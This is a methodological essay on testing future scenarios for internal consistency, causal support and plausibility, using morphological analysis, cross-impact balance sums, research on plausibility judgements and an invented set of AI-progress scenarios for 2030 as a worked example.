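Raters often rate a pair low because they have never seen it, and the instructions can encourage this. Ritchey's *General Morphological Analysis* (2022) describes conflicts with facts as pairings that raters judge "highly improbable or implausible", and the earlier article also includes both the impossible and the highly improbable. A rater who follows this wording will exclude improbable pairs as well as impossible ones. To guard against this, Ritchey tells raters to stay open to combinations that at first seem impossible or just weird.

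Kempf's bachelor's thesis, *Visualizing General Morphological Analysis via Multidimensional Scaling* (2015), unintentionally shows how a combination can be marked as inconsistent when it is only improbable. It applies general morphological analysis to four friends planning a holiday, with factors such as duration, transport, accommodation and cost. One combination marked as inconsistent is a trip of less than a day, on foot, for €100 to €250 per person. That is unusual, but a mountain guide and a good dinner would account for the cost. Kempf acknowledges that many combinations were marked inconsistent because they seemed so improbable.

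In the AI example, the pair most at risk of being wrongly excluded is probably A3 D2, in which progress accelerates and many organisations have the strongest systems. A rater who believes that fast progress takes enormous budgets may give it −3, which would exclude 3 × 3 = 9 of the 54 combinations. But the leading firms could publish their systems or have them stolen. Before giving −3, the rater should spend a minute or two trying to think of circumstances in which both levels hold. If there are any, the pair is at worst unusual. Seeve and Vilkkumaa leave probabilities out at this stage because they would bias the selection towards business as usual.

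The share of combinations that survive is a rough check on the ratings. Ritchey reports that between 1% and 10% survive in most models, but that many more often survive in scenario models of the distant future, because so little can be ruled out with confidence that far ahead. Although 2030 is only a few years away, people rating AI scenarios for that year should not be much more confident than those rating the distant future. If only three or four of the 54 combinations survived, it would be sensible to suspect the ratings before concluding that so few futures are possible.

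Ritchey says that beginners also exclude too much by looking for conflicts between every two factors, and advises them to ask first whether the factors are directly connected. A rater might give A3 C1 a −2 because accelerating progress leads to failures of control, and those failures lead to rules. That reasoning depends on factor B, and the rating of B3 C1 already includes it. Counting it again under A3 C1 would penalise Worst twice. It would also penalise futures in which progress accelerates, control is reliable and governments see no need for binding rules.

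Written reasons make these mistakes visible. When a judgement isn't obvious, Ritchey wants raters to note their reason immediately, because they will soon forget it. This applies to pairs they allow as well as pairs they exclude, and they should be able to give an example of any pair they allow. "Never happened before" is a reason to call a pair unusual, but calling it inconsistent requires a reason such as "the treaty bans what the other level describes".

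Sometimes the reasons show a problem with the factors themselves. If two neighbouring levels of a factor get the same ratings against all the levels of the other factors, they are too close together and the analyst can merge them. If raters keep answering "it depends", a level is probably too broad and needs splitting. For this reason, Ritchey treats the first round of ratings as part of designing the factors and expects some factors to change.

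### How many ratings

Analysts rate pairs because the number of ratings grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. The electricity company needs 183 ratings for its 1,728 combinations. Ten factors of four levels each form 45 pairs with 16 cells each, so 720 ratings cover about a million combinations. Fifteen such factors require 1,680 ratings. Seeve and Vilkkumaa regard ten to fifteen factors as the practical maximum. The obstacle is the time it takes to rate the pairs. At one minute per rating, 720 ratings take twelve hours, while their program finds the most consistent combinations of fourteen factors on a laptop in less than ten seconds.

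People who are tired or in a hurry will rate carelessly, and the finished table doesn't show it. In the project for the emergency supply organisation, consultants rated all the pairs, and the organisation's staff then reviewed the ratings with them and revised some. This saves the staff much of the work, though they may be inclined to accept a number that is already in the cell. *Improving scenario-technique by a semiautomatized consistency assessment based on pattern recognition* gives the effort of rating as one reason small firms seldom use the scenario technique, and presents a way to automate part of it. Automation saves the most time on routine pairs, but people should still rate pairs such as B3 C1 themselves, because the argument between raters is more useful there than the number.

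Rating pairs instead of whole combinations saves no time when there are few combinations. The AI example has 45 pairs to rate and 54 combinations, and a rater could read all 54 combinations in about the same time. Pairs are still easier to judge, and the reasons are easier to write down. Someone who only has to judge the four finished scenarios needs just 19 ratings, because each scenario contains six pairs and five of the resulting 24 are repeats. The other 26 ratings are needed only to look for better combinations.

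### Three levels that clash together

A combination can be impossible even if every pair within it is possible. In Kempf's holiday example, the friends could spend one to two weeks in an all-inclusive hotel. They could also stay in an all-inclusive hotel for €250 to €500 if the stay is short, or go away for one to two weeks at that price if they sleep in tents. But they could not spend one to two weeks in an all-inclusive hotel for €250 to €500, at least at the prices Kempf assumes.

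Something similar can happen in the AI example with A3, C3 and D2. International limits could hold while progress accelerates if inspectors had only a few firms to watch. They could hold with many developers if the technology changed slowly enough for inspectors to keep up. Progress could accelerate with many developers if there were no limits to enforce. But with both many developers and accelerating progress, it is hard to see how anyone would enforce the limits. A rater can be right to give each pair a mild positive rating, but the three combinations that contain all three levels still need to be checked again.

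Rating every set of three levels would be thorough but is rarely practical. Seeve and Vilkkumaa calculate that their ten-factor project would have needed 7,680 ratings instead of 720. They suggest rating sets of three only for selected factors, and Kempf tried this. In the holiday example, 397 pair ratings cut 16,200 combinations to 4,641. Kempf then chose groups of three factors, most involving cost, that seemed likely to produce inconsistencies, and rated 678 sets of three levels. This left 1,786 combinations. Some of that reduction is spurious, since it includes cases like the expensive walk, but the pair ratings had clearly missed many inconsistent combinations.

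An older remedy suits small sets better. Russell Rhyne, who developed the method for studies of the future, went straight from checking pairs to reading each surviving combination as a whole. Kempf reports that in one of Rhyne's studies checking pairs had reduced 189,000 combinations to fewer than 100, so this was manageable. Reading four scenarios this way takes a few minutes, and the reader only has to check whether any two levels together make a third impossible.

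### Consistent in 2030, with no way to get there

The pair ratings describe a single moment, so a combination can be free of conflict even though no sequence of events leads to it from the present. Seeve and Vilkkumaa concede that their method ignores chains of events. In the project for the emergency supply organisation, the writers dealt with this afterwards by giving each scenario a three-phase timeline from 2018 to 2030 and a diagram of how its main forces and events depended on one another.

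Timing can change a rating in either direction. Suppose the writer of Worst replaces C1 with C3, so that control fails at scale and international limits are in force. Most raters would rate this pair highly, because disasters often lead to treaties. But if control first fails in the autumn of 2030, governments have only weeks to negotiate the limits and bring them into force, so the scenario has no path to its end even though the pair fits together.

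The same late date would make the original version of Worst more consistent. If the failures began in October 2030, it would hardly be surprising that governments had adopted little by December, and the −3 for B3 C1 would be much too low. The rater who gave that score presumably imagined failures that had gone on for years. The level "Control fails at scale" covers both cases, so the analyst could split it into early and late failure. A simpler test is to have the writer also state the level of each factor at an earlier date, such as the end of 2028. The rater can then check that combination too, and ask whether each change could happen between the two dates.

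## Checking whether the causes inside a scenario support its outcome

Two levels may be compatible even though nothing in the scenario would bring either about. The pairwise consistency table can't show this, because it has one rating per pair and ignores which level influences the other. Cross-impact balance analysis (CIB) uses a separate rating for each direction. The analyst adds up the influences within a scenario and checks whether they lead to the levels the writer chose. Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, traces the method to a 2001 study of the liberalisation of European electricity markets. The method first appeared in print in 2006.

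### Adding up the influences

The expert takes one level as given, for example high income per head, and judges its direct influence on a level of another factor, for example high educational attainment. Under the original instruction, which Lloyd and Schweizer (2013) quote in *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*, experts imagine that they know nothing else about the system and say whether the given level is a clue for or against the other factor having the second level. They usually rate the influence on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. A positive rating means that the first level promotes the second, a negative rating means that the first hinders the second, and 0 means that there is no direct influence.

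To test a scenario, the analyst takes each factor in turn and adds up the ratings that each of its levels receives from the rest of the scenario:

b(l) = Σ r(mᵢ → l), summed over all the other factors i

Here l is a level of the factor under test, mᵢ is the level of factor i in the scenario, and r is the rating of the influence of mᵢ on l. The scenario is consistent if each factor's level in the scenario has the highest sum of any level of that factor, or ties for it. Otherwise, the analyst measures how far the sum for each factor's level in the scenario falls below that factor's highest sum, and the largest of these gaps is the inconsistency score.

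Lloyd and Schweizer illustrate this with global trends in population, income and education. Low population, high income and high education support one another. Education raises incomes, both hold population down, and high incomes help keep education high. If education is low instead, nothing in the scenario promotes it, and it doesn't promote the other two levels. The inconsistency score is then 33, the gap between sums of 13 and −20. With only two influences on each factor, ratings from −3 to +3 could produce a gap of at most 12, so this table must use a wider scale. Scores from different tables are therefore not comparable.

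### The government response in Worst

In the example set, the Worst scenario combines accelerating progress (A3), control that fails at scale (B3), a mostly non-binding government response (C1) and a few leading firms (D1). The invented ratings below show how A3, B3 and D1 influence the government response.

| Influence from | C1 little that binds | C2 national rules | C3 international limits |
|---|---|---|---|
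| A3 progress accelerates | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| B3 control fails at scale | −3 | +1 | +2 |
| D1 a few firms lead | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | −3 | +1 | +2 |

The rater thinks fast progress and failures of control both push governments towards setting limits, while a few rich firms can lobby against those limits. C3 has the highest sum, five points above C1, which the Worst scenario assumes.

A3's influence on C1 is rated −1, although the same pair scored +1 in the consistency table. The +1 reflected C1's influence on A3, since few rules slow the developers down. The −1 is for the opposite direction, because accelerating progress gives governments a reason to act. Both judgements can be right, but the consistency table allows only one score per pair.

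The ratings from A3 and D1 cancel out, so the sums equal the ratings in the B3 row. The result therefore depends on how governments react when control fails. The only change to a single rating that could make C1 consistent with the rest of the scenario is raising the influence of B3 on C1 from −3 to at least +2. The rater would then have to believe that large failures encourage governments to leave AI alone, which is hard to defend.

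The writer could do better by arguing from rivalry between states. If fast progress makes governments afraid of falling behind, the A3 row might become +1, 0, −1. If the leading firms also have more political influence than the rater assumed, the D1 row might become +2, −1, −2. With the B3 row unchanged, the sums are 0, 0 and −1, so C1 ties for the highest. One explanation covers all five changed ratings, and the writer can put it into the story. The other three factors still need the same test.

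Changing the level from C1 to C3 can cause a new problem elsewhere, even if it seems simpler. Suppose that B3 and D1 together give the three levels of progress, A1 to A3, sums of −1, +1 and 0. C1 (few binding rules) adds −1, 0 and +1, which makes the sums −2, +1 and +1, so accelerating progress (A3) ties for the highest. C3 (international limits) instead adds +1, +1 and −2. The sums are then 0, +2 and −2, and accelerating progress is four points below continuing progress (A2).

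Weimer-Jehle shows the same effect in Somewhereland, an invented country with six factors, where correcting one factor makes another inconsistent. Analysts therefore usually use software to test every combination. Somewhereland has 486 combinations, and ten of them pass this test and count as scenarios.

### What the check found in the climate storylines

Climate researchers have applied CIB to scenarios already in wide use. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) contained 40 quantified scenarios based on four storylines. According to Lloyd and Schweizer, the writers began with two uncertainties: whether the world would become more globalised or more regional, and whether development policy would be conventional or sustainable. They then discussed as a group which trends in population, economic growth and energy would suit each of the four combinations. The storylines were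 meant to keep these trends consistent. The IPCC says, for instance, that rapid technological change would not fit well with stagnant incomes.

Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, used CIB to test how well this had worked. According to Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler reconstructed the storylines' assumptions about how the factors influence one another. The four storylines varied widely in internal consistency, and several fully consistent scenarios were missing from the set.

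Schweizer's *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* gives more detail from an earlier dissertation study of the same scenarios. Some scenarios described self-reinforcing trends, while others were unstable and looked more like transitions. Futures with very high carbon use were perfectly consistent, and their emissions could exceed those in the IPCC's set. Schweizer concludes that the scenarios are not equally plausible as descriptions of long-term trends, although the IPCC had presented them as if they were.

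The finding about high-carbon futures matters most to anyone using the set, because the group discussions had neglected such futures. Schweizer adds that the study anticipated observations that global emissions were growing as fast as in the IPCC's highest scenarios. This is weak support for the method, since the observations were published between 2006 and 2008, before Schweizer completed the dissertation in 2010.

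In *Telling better stories*, Kemp-Benedict (2012) considered CIB useful for building the next round of climate scenarios. Schweizer and O'Neill tried it for that purpose with 13 factors of three levels each, which give about 1.5 million combinations, and examined the 1,000 most consistent. They found that the quality of governance strongly influenced how hard it would be for societies to adapt to climate change, although most of the experts who supplied ratings had never modelled governance. Lloyd and Schweizer say a group discussion would probably have missed this. They may be right, but Schweizer worked on both papers, and no group discussed the same factors for comparison.

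### When stories are joined to simulation models

Many environmental scenarios combine a story with model results. The writers draft the story, translate it into numbers for a simulation model, run the model and then revise the story. Supporters of this approach expect the simulation to expose contradictions in the story, but it can do so only for the parts that the model includes.

Kosow examined two projects that used CIB to find consistent combinations, then built stories or model inputs from them. One prepared input data for environmental models of Germany in 2030, and the other developed scenarios for Lima's water management in 2040. Kosow interviewed 32 people and compared successive versions of the scenarios, using two criteria.

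Kosow judged traceability by whether a user could follow which developments the writers considered, how they assumed these would influence one another, how they composed each scenario and why they chose this set. People in both projects could easily follow which developments the writers had considered. The rest was much harder for outsiders and for anyone without expertise in the method, including some of the projects' own modellers. The CIB table records the assumed influences, but readers can no longer see them once somebody has turned the combination into a story or a data set.

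Consistency, the other criterion, has four levels in Kosow's scheme: within a scenario, across the set, between the story and its numerical version, and between the models that underlie them. Consistency was high within the scenarios and across the set, except in one of the four Lima scenarios, where the team gave up the CIB structure near the end because the group would not otherwise have supported the set. The Lima stories and numbers agreed only superficially, and neither project made its simulation model fully consistent with its CIB table.

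The good results within scenarios are unsurprising, because Kosow measured them by CIB's own rule and the projects had used CIB to select the combinations. Kosow also works at ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart institute where the method was developed. The weaknesses are more informative. A judge who receives a story with model results should ask for the table of influences and the reasons for its ratings, then check a few important influences in the model. In the AI example, a story might say that failures of control lead to regulation, while the model treats regulation as a fixed input. The numbers could look compatible with the story even though the model leaves out the story's main cause.

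### How far to trust the sums

The case for adding up ratings is that people can't weigh many influences in their heads. Weimer-Jehle points out that ten factors have 90 possible influences on one another, of which about half usually matter. Lloyd and Schweizer also cite a review of 136 studies, which found that formulas almost always did as well as professional judgement or better at tasks such as predicting parole violations.

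This comparison is limited because researchers could check those predictions against what happened, but a scenario set in the future has no outcome yet. The sums also depend entirely on the experts' judgements, so a mistaken belief that the experts share will appear in the result. Weimer-Jehle lists this among the method's limitations, saying that it studies mental models of reality rather than reality itself.

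Collecting the ratings takes a lot of work. The study with 13 factors needed 13 × 12 × 9 = 1,404 of them. Experts typically supplied 108 in about an hour, so filling the table once takes around 13 hours of expert time, not counting recruitment and briefing. The full AI example needs 90 ratings, twice as many as the consistency table. A judge needs 33 to test only Worst and 65 to test all four scenarios.

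Computing also limits the size of a complete search, though few scenario sets will reach that limit. Lloyd and Schweizer put it at about ten billion combinations. A German study of obesity had 43 factors with two levels each, or 8.8 trillion combinations, so its analysts had to sample them at random.

Small changes in the ratings can change the result. If Worst had national rules instead of few binding ones, its government response would score only one point below the highest sum. A one-point gap is too small to count against the scenario, because another rater could easily reverse the order. Weimer-Jehle therefore uses a threshold for significant inconsistency that depends on the number of factors.

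The five-point gap for C1 is more robust. If no rating is wrong by more than one point, at least six of the nine would have to be wrong to C1's disadvantage before it tied for the highest sum. But these errors may not be independent, because a rater who generally expects governments to respond to danger will lean the same way in several cells. Having a second rater fill in the column separately is therefore better than adjusting the first rater's numbers at random. If the two disagree, the judge can test the scenario with each set of ratings before combining them, because the sum of the two tables may represent a view that neither rater holds.

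Strengthening the assumed influence of global environmental policy made a group of low-emission scenarios in Schweizer's study much more consistent. The high-carbon futures remained consistent when the ratings changed, so that finding deserves more confidence. A report on a CIB check should make this distinction.

Adding up the ratings also assumes that each influence stays the same whatever else is happening. International limits, for example, might slow progress when a few firms have the strongest systems but not when many do, and a single rating for C3 on A3 cannot represent both cases. Weimer-Jehle addresses this by using separate tables for the different conditions. This adds work and is probably worthwhile only for a few important influences.

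### Scenarios in the middle of a change

CIB does not assign dates to its scenarios. It searches for combinations whose levels keep one another in place, which the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* calls "possible stable futures". A scenario can fail because it is impossible, because it is very unlikely, or because it describes a situation that is about to change, and the inconsistency score does not distinguish these cases. Kosow reports that some critics therefore reject consistency as a principle for complex systems, arguing that inconsistencies point to change.

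The criticism is stronger for the IPCC's storylines than for the AI scenarios. The IPCC's storylines describe trends over a century, so it is reasonable to expect them to be fairly stable. The AI scenarios describe 2030, when governments may not yet have responded to recent failures of control. If so, the five-point gap in Worst would be a sign of growing pressure for international limits rather than a reason to call the scenario impossible.

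Discarding such scenarios is especially risky when the set is used to estimate a danger, because an inconsistency score is not a probability and even a short-lived situation can do great harm. In *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022) consider versions of cross-impact analysis without probabilities problematic in risk assessment, where analysts usually prefer overestimating a risk to underestimating it.

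To find out whether Worst is a transition, the judge can ask the writer when the failures began and what happens in 2031 and 2032. If they began in late 2030 and governments adopt limits a year later, C1 can stay, but the writer should say that it is temporary. If they began in 2027 and governments still do nothing in 2032, the scenario needs a reason, such as the rivalry between states described above. A company testing its plans should prepare for strict rules soon after 2030 in the first case, but should not count on them in the second.

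## Testing whether a scenario is plausible

A scenario can pass the checks on consistency and causes even if nobody has shown that it could happen. For example, a scenario for 2030 might include cheap fusion power, plentiful electricity and falling energy prices. These fit together, and each leads to the next, but showing that fusion could be cheap by 2030 requires evidence from outside the scenario.

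People who call a scenario plausible don't always mean that there are stated grounds for it, so two reviewers may seem to disagree when they are answering different questions.

### Four meanings of "plausible"

*Understanding "plausibility"* (Urueña, 2019) reports that scholars present plausibility as a criterion every scenario has to meet, but do not agree on what it means or how to test for it. At least four meanings are in use. They can be illustrated with the claim that in 2029 a failure of AI systems stops card payments across Europe for a week.

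A scenario in which card payments fail for a week could be called plausible in four senses. In the weakest sense, it is plausible if it could happen given present knowledge. No law of nature prevents it, and banks depend heavily on software, so it meets this test. A stricter test requires evidence that something like it has already happened. Card payments have failed before, but usually for hours, so there is precedent for an outage but not for one this long. In a third sense, the scenario is plausible if the audience believes it, which a bank's board may do more readily in the month after an outage. Finally, some people call a scenario plausible when they mean that it is worth acting on. A bank might sensibly prepare for a week without cards even if the evidence for it is weak, because keeping extra cash in its machines costs little.

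Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, combine the first two senses. They call a scenario sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable", and they treat this as separate from how probable, consistent or desirable it is. They developed a set of plausibility indications, which are signs that a scenario could become reality, and tried them on scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. The study, which is also a chapter of Keeler's dissertation, *Quenching Our Thirst for Future Knowledge* (2014), appraises the individual projections for 2050, which correspond roughly to levels here, and a whole scenario called Phoenix Overwhelmed. Keeler expects the indications to help radically different scenarios gain legitimacy, which seems right because scenarios that resemble the present need little written defence.

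The judge should base the verdict on evidence, as Wiek and colleagues do, and record the audience's belief separately. Belief matters because people rarely use a scenario they find absurd, but it can change quickly without any change in what could happen in 2029. Whether to act is a separate decision, because it also depends on how bad the event would be and what preparing for it would cost.

### Plausible and probable

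Scenario planners often say they work with plausibility and leave probability to forecasters. Ramirez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, trace the history of both words in English and in scenario planning. They find that the choice between the two has shaped the differences between schools of scenario planning. They want to replace this either/or choice with a wider range of combinations, though they describe their conclusions as tentative. Whether scenarios should carry probabilities remains disputed, but a judge can test the grounds for a scenario without settling that question.

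People may not distinguish between the two words even when they are told to. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested this in a simulated scenario exercise about the UK. Some participants considered further waves of coronavirus and others the housing market. The researchers asked them to look at groups of connected driving forces and give values for the outcome, such as the number of deaths, that were extreme yet still "probable", "plausible" or "surprising", depending on the condition.

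The values in the "probable" and "plausible" conditions did not differ significantly. Participants evidently did pay attention to the wording, because "surprising" produced more extreme values than either of the other words. A follow-up analysis also found that they understood "probable" and "plausible" in much the same way. A judge who asks a panel only whether a scenario is plausible will therefore probably learn how likely its members think it is, so it is better to ask for the reasons behind their answers.

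### Why a gut judgement is weak evidence

Connell and Keane (2006) argue in *A Model of Plausibility* that people judge plausibility by how well a story fits what they already know. A story fits well if several separate pieces of knowledge support it, the explanation is simple, and the reader has to invent few extra details. For example, it is plausible that a balloon lands on a pin and bursts, but less plausible that it melts, because the reader has to invent a very hot pin. In earlier experiments, Connell and Keane had found that people consider a pair of events more plausible when one seems to cause the other than when one merely follows the other.

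In *Making the Implausible Plausible*, Connell tested whether people would accept an implausible pair of events as plausible if they first had to connect the two events. She wrote twenty pairs of sentences in which the first event caused the second, then shuffled the second sentences to produce pairs such as a surgeon performing an operation and a candle flickering. She divided 36 students at random into three equal groups. One group only judged whether each pair was plausible. Before judging, another group wrote down how long after the first event the second had happened, and the third group wrote down why it had happened. A further 36 students did the same tasks but rated each pair from 0 to 10. Connell left three pairs out of the analysis because more than 80% of the group that only judged plausibility had accepted them.

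| Task before judging | Pairs accepted as plausible | Mean rating (other students) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 3.5 |
| Say how long after | 42% | 5.0 |
| Explain why | 65% | 5.2 |

Explaining the second event more than doubled the acceptance rate, although the students received no new facts. Ratings also rose, but no more with an explanation than with a time, since the difference between 5.0 and 5.2 was not significant. Pairs with an obvious cause had scored 7.8 in Connell and Keane's earlier work, so an invented connection made a pair acceptable without making it highly plausible.

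The students were not necessarily irrational. Thinking of a way an event could happen is some reason to consider it possible, and raters who check pairs of levels should look for such circumstances before they rule a pair out. Asking "why did it happen?" also implies that it did happen, and a student who has just explained an event may feel awkward about rejecting it. But a conceivable cause is not enough to make an event plausible. In another of Connell's pairs, the teacher may have knocked over a vase while stepping back to look at a misspelled word, but nothing in the pair suggests that she did.

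A scenario writer is in much the same position as the students who had to explain, but has spent weeks explaining. The writer's own sense that the story is plausible therefore deserves little weight. Readers may be less affected because they only read the explanations, but Connell's experiments did not test that situation.

Her results also show that a simple yes gives little indication of how plausible people find a pair. The students accepted 65% of the pairs they had explained, yet similar students rated these pairs only 5.2 out of 10 on average. Connell found no rating above which everyone accepts a pair, but she estimates that a pair needs a rating of about 7 for 90% of people to accept it.

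The way a writer tells a story can also affect how plausible it seems. In *Narrative Plausibility*, Canter, Grieve and colleagues (2003) asked members of the public to rate invented statements by crime suspects out of 100. In one study, 60 people each read two versions of a suspect's account of a fatal fight. The average rating was 71.6 when the events were in the usual order and 61.7 when they were jumbled. Adding a sentence in which the suspect mentioned earlier fights lowered the average to 62.0 for the ordered version and 45.3 for the jumbled one.

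Earlier fights are arguably relevant to whether the suspect is telling the truth, but the order of the sentences does not change what happened. The effect of order is not reliable, however. In a previous study with 80 people, order made no overall difference, and one statement scored higher when the researchers reversed its order, perhaps because its new opening worked as a summary. The scale also mixed plausibility with qualities such as honesty, which matter more for a suspect than for a scenario. Still, when a set contains one polished story and three rough ones, it seems fairer to reduce all four to lists of claims before comparing them.

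There is less direct evidence about people who use scenarios. Derbyshire and colleagues cite research by Walton and others in which participants in scenario planning judged plausibility by "what has gone on before". The most detailed study is probably Schmidt-Scheele's *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios* (2020). Schmidt-Scheele took hypotheses from the philosophy of science, cognitive psychology, narrative theory and linguistics, and tested the main ones in an experiment with quantitative and qualitative parts. The book maps the indicators that bear on plausibility and explains how assessments vary with the scenario method, so a difference between two scenarios' scores may partly reflect how their writers made them. Derbyshire and colleagues cite the book as evidence that people compare new information with their existing picture of the world.

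A gut judgement of plausibility contains some information, because what people already know is often correct. But it also depends on how familiar the scenario feels and how well its story is told, and a score alone does not show how much each of the three contributed.

### Splitting the story into claims

*The plausibility transition model for sensemaking* (Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2023) examines 23 cases in which people tried to make sense of complex situations. In its model, people build a story as a chain of states and judge whether each transition makes sense. The model describes how people judge plausibility but doesn't show that they judge it well. It does suggest checking a scenario one transition at a time, which makes a reader less likely to overlook a weak middle because the beginning was convincing.

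The judge first writes the scenario as a list of claims in chronological order. A claim is small enough when a single finding could count against it. "Society adapts to AI" is too large, while "by 2029 most hospitals in the country use AI to read X-rays" is about right. The judge leaves out details that do not affect the outcome, such as the name of the software company.

Next to each claim, the judge writes the grounds for it under four headings:

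- Precedent: whether something similar has happened, where, and how it differed.
- Mechanism: what would bring the event about, and whether that process is known to work.
- Resources: whether the money, people, materials and legal powers exist or could exist in time.
- Speed: how fast the change has to be, compared with the fastest similar change on record.

A claim does not need all four. A new technology has no exact precedent, so the case for it depends more on its mechanism, and requiring a precedent would rule out most of what makes scenarios useful. The resources and the speed still need checking, because writers tend to leave them out. A writer may explain convincingly why a country would build twenty nuclear power stations but never mention that it has to train the engineers first.

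The judge then rates the grounds for each claim as strong, partial or missing, marks the weakest claim that the outcome depends on, and gives the scenario the same rating as that claim. An average could hide a weak claim, just as it can hide a contradiction between two levels. This rule is still a little lenient on long scenarios, because ten claims with partial grounds give more opportunities for failure than two. The report should therefore also state how many claims have only partial grounds.

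Claims late in a story are harder to judge because they depend on earlier imagined events. Nordmann's *(Im)Plausibility2* uses "plausibility squared" for judgements about what is plausible in an imagined world that is itself only more or less plausible. Suppose a story has a large AI disaster in 2028 and a strict treaty in 2029. Today's politics are a poor guide to whether the treaty is plausible, because the disaster would have changed them. To avoid counting doubts about the disaster twice, the judge has to take it as given and look for evidence that would still apply afterwards, such as what governments did after comparable shocks.

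The judge then gives the list to people outside the project and asks them to challenge its claims. They should receive the list without the story, so that good writing doesn't sway them, and each should focus on the claims they know most about. The writer may reply, but only with further grounds. A new plot development added in reply, such as a billionaire who covers all the costs, is a new claim and needs its own grounds.

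Finally, the judge writes down what evidence would change the verdict and by when it could appear. Doing this before the evidence arrives makes that evidence harder to explain away.

### A worked claim: AI systems do most AI research

The Best and Worst scenarios in the example set both assume that AI progress accelerates, so their writers need to explain why. Suppose they both write that by the end of 2028 AI systems do most of the research at the leading AI companies, and that this speeds up progress. That explanation contains at least five separate claims.

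| Claim | Grounds for | Grounds against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The systems can write and run most experiments. | They already write code, and a test soon shows whether code works. | A long project has many steps that no automatic test covers. |
| 2. They can choose good questions and judge the results. | They can learn from records of past research. | It may take months to find out whether a question was worth asking. |
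| 3. The companies have enough computing power. | They are building more data centres. | Experiments compete with paying customers for the same chips. |
| 4. Managers let the systems work without constant checks. | Checking every step would cancel much of the time saved. | One unnoticed error can waste an expensive experiment. |
| 5. More research makes progress faster. | Better methods have contributed to past progress. | The remaining problems may be harder. |

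Before weighing these grounds, the judge has to ask what "most" refers to. Suppose, using invented figures, that a leading company reports in 2026 that AI systems write 70% of its new code. If writing code takes up 40% of researchers' working time, and the systems save time in proportion, they do 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of the research work. To pass 50%, they would also have to do over a third of the work that isn't coding (more than 22 of the remaining 60 percentage points). Even 28% may be too high, because people may still write the most difficult code.

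Suppose that, in the same year, an outside group gives the systems ten open-ended research projects, and experienced researchers consider only two of the results good enough to build on. This is consistent with the company's figure, because the company's report supports claim 1 and the outside test counts against claim 2. Both sources have weaknesses. The company may profit from appearing far ahead, and outsiders cannot easily check its count. The outside group tested only ten projects, perhaps with systems that the company had replaced by the time the results came out.

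Estimating speed requires measurements from more than one date. Suppose independent evaluators put the systems' share of all research work at 10% in mid-2025 and 20% in mid-2026. If the share keeps growing by ten points a year, it will be 45% at the end of 2028, so the claim narrowly fails. If it keeps doubling every year, it will pass 50% before the end of 2027. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which pattern is right, and the doubling must eventually stop because the share cannot exceed 100%. The required speed is therefore possible, but only if the share grows faster than ten points a year.

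On this invented evidence, claim 1 has strong grounds and claim 2 has the weakest, partial at best. The whole sentence is therefore only partly grounded for the end of 2028. The writers could move the date to the end of 2029, when even steady growth of ten points a year would give 55%. That would make the speed of change more plausible, but it wouldn't resolve the doubts about judging results. It would also make Worst harder to justify, because only a year would remain for progress to accelerate and for control to fail at scale before the end of 2030.

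A combination can still be plausible if the story behind it contains a weak claim. Best and Worst require progress to accelerate, which might happen for other reasons, such as a sharp rise in investment or a better training method. The writers can replace the weak claim, but they then have to support the new one.

An evaluator might record that the verdict will rise if, by the end of 2027, outside researchers accept at least half the results of projects that AI systems have carried out from question to conclusion. It will fall if the acceptance rate has barely changed by then, even if the systems write nearly all the code. A company's announcement that AI writes a higher share of its code would not change the verdict, since the grounds for claim 1 are already strong.

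### Who gives the verdict

If plausibility depends on fit with existing knowledge, people with different knowledge will judge the same scenario differently. An AI researcher knows which parts of an experiment are slow, and an electricity grid planner knows how long it takes to connect a data centre. Neither is an expert on the whole scenario, which is another reason to judge it claim by claim. The grid planner's opinion should count for more on claim 3, and the researcher's should count for more on claim 2.

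Experts can misjudge plausibility too. They may know the obstacles in detail but underestimate how quickly others will get round them, or they may have watched rapid progress for so long that they expect it everywhere. It helps if experts write down their reasons, because a non-specialist can then at least check whether they have described how the scenario would come about or only said that they are confident.

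Interests are harder to deal with. Staff at an AI company may gain from the belief that their systems will soon do research, because that belief attracts investors. An organisation that campaigns about the dangers of AI may also benefit from it, while a critic who has spent years calling the technology overrated has a reputation to lose. Having an interest doesn't make any of them wrong. Wishes can also distort the judgement of people who have no such stake. Klein and colleagues describe a model by Lombardi and others in which people regard desirable outcomes as more plausible.

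A project can mix plausibility and preference by design. *Negotiating Plausibility* (Selin, 2011) examines NanoFutures, a scenario project about the social, political, economic and ethical implications of nanotechnology. The project set out to develop plausible visions, find out which ones the public preferred, and refine them based on those preferences. This makes sense for a public debate. For testing plans, it is safer to settle each vision's plausibility before anyone votes on it, because a popular vision may otherwise receive more work and look better grounded as a result.

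People may also trust a scenario because they know its publisher, rather than because of the evidence for it. *Exploring possible futures or reinforcing the status quo* (Braunreiter and colleagues, 2023) found that executives in the Swiss energy industry often kept to a limited set of the many scenarios available, and that familiarity with the publisher was an important guide. This is understandable when the models behind the scenarios are too complicated for most users to check, and a reputation for careful work is some evidence of quality. But it is weak evidence that a particular claim is well founded, so reviewers should see the claims without the author's name wherever possible.

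A panel of three or four is probably enough for a small set of scenarios, as long as its members don't all stand to gain from the same answer. Before hearing the others, each member writes down their reasons and any job, investment or public position that the verdict could affect. The judge should look especially at claims that people accept against their own interest. If a company's head of research says that its systems still choose poor questions, that is better evidence against claim 2 than the same remark from a competitor.

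## Checking whether people and institutions in the scenario react

A scenario can be implausible even when every technical claim is well supported, if nobody in it responds to the problems. For example, systems fail and newspapers report the failures, but ministers, managers and voters carry on as before. Sleepwalk bias is the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avert a disaster they see coming.

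### Why writers leave out the response

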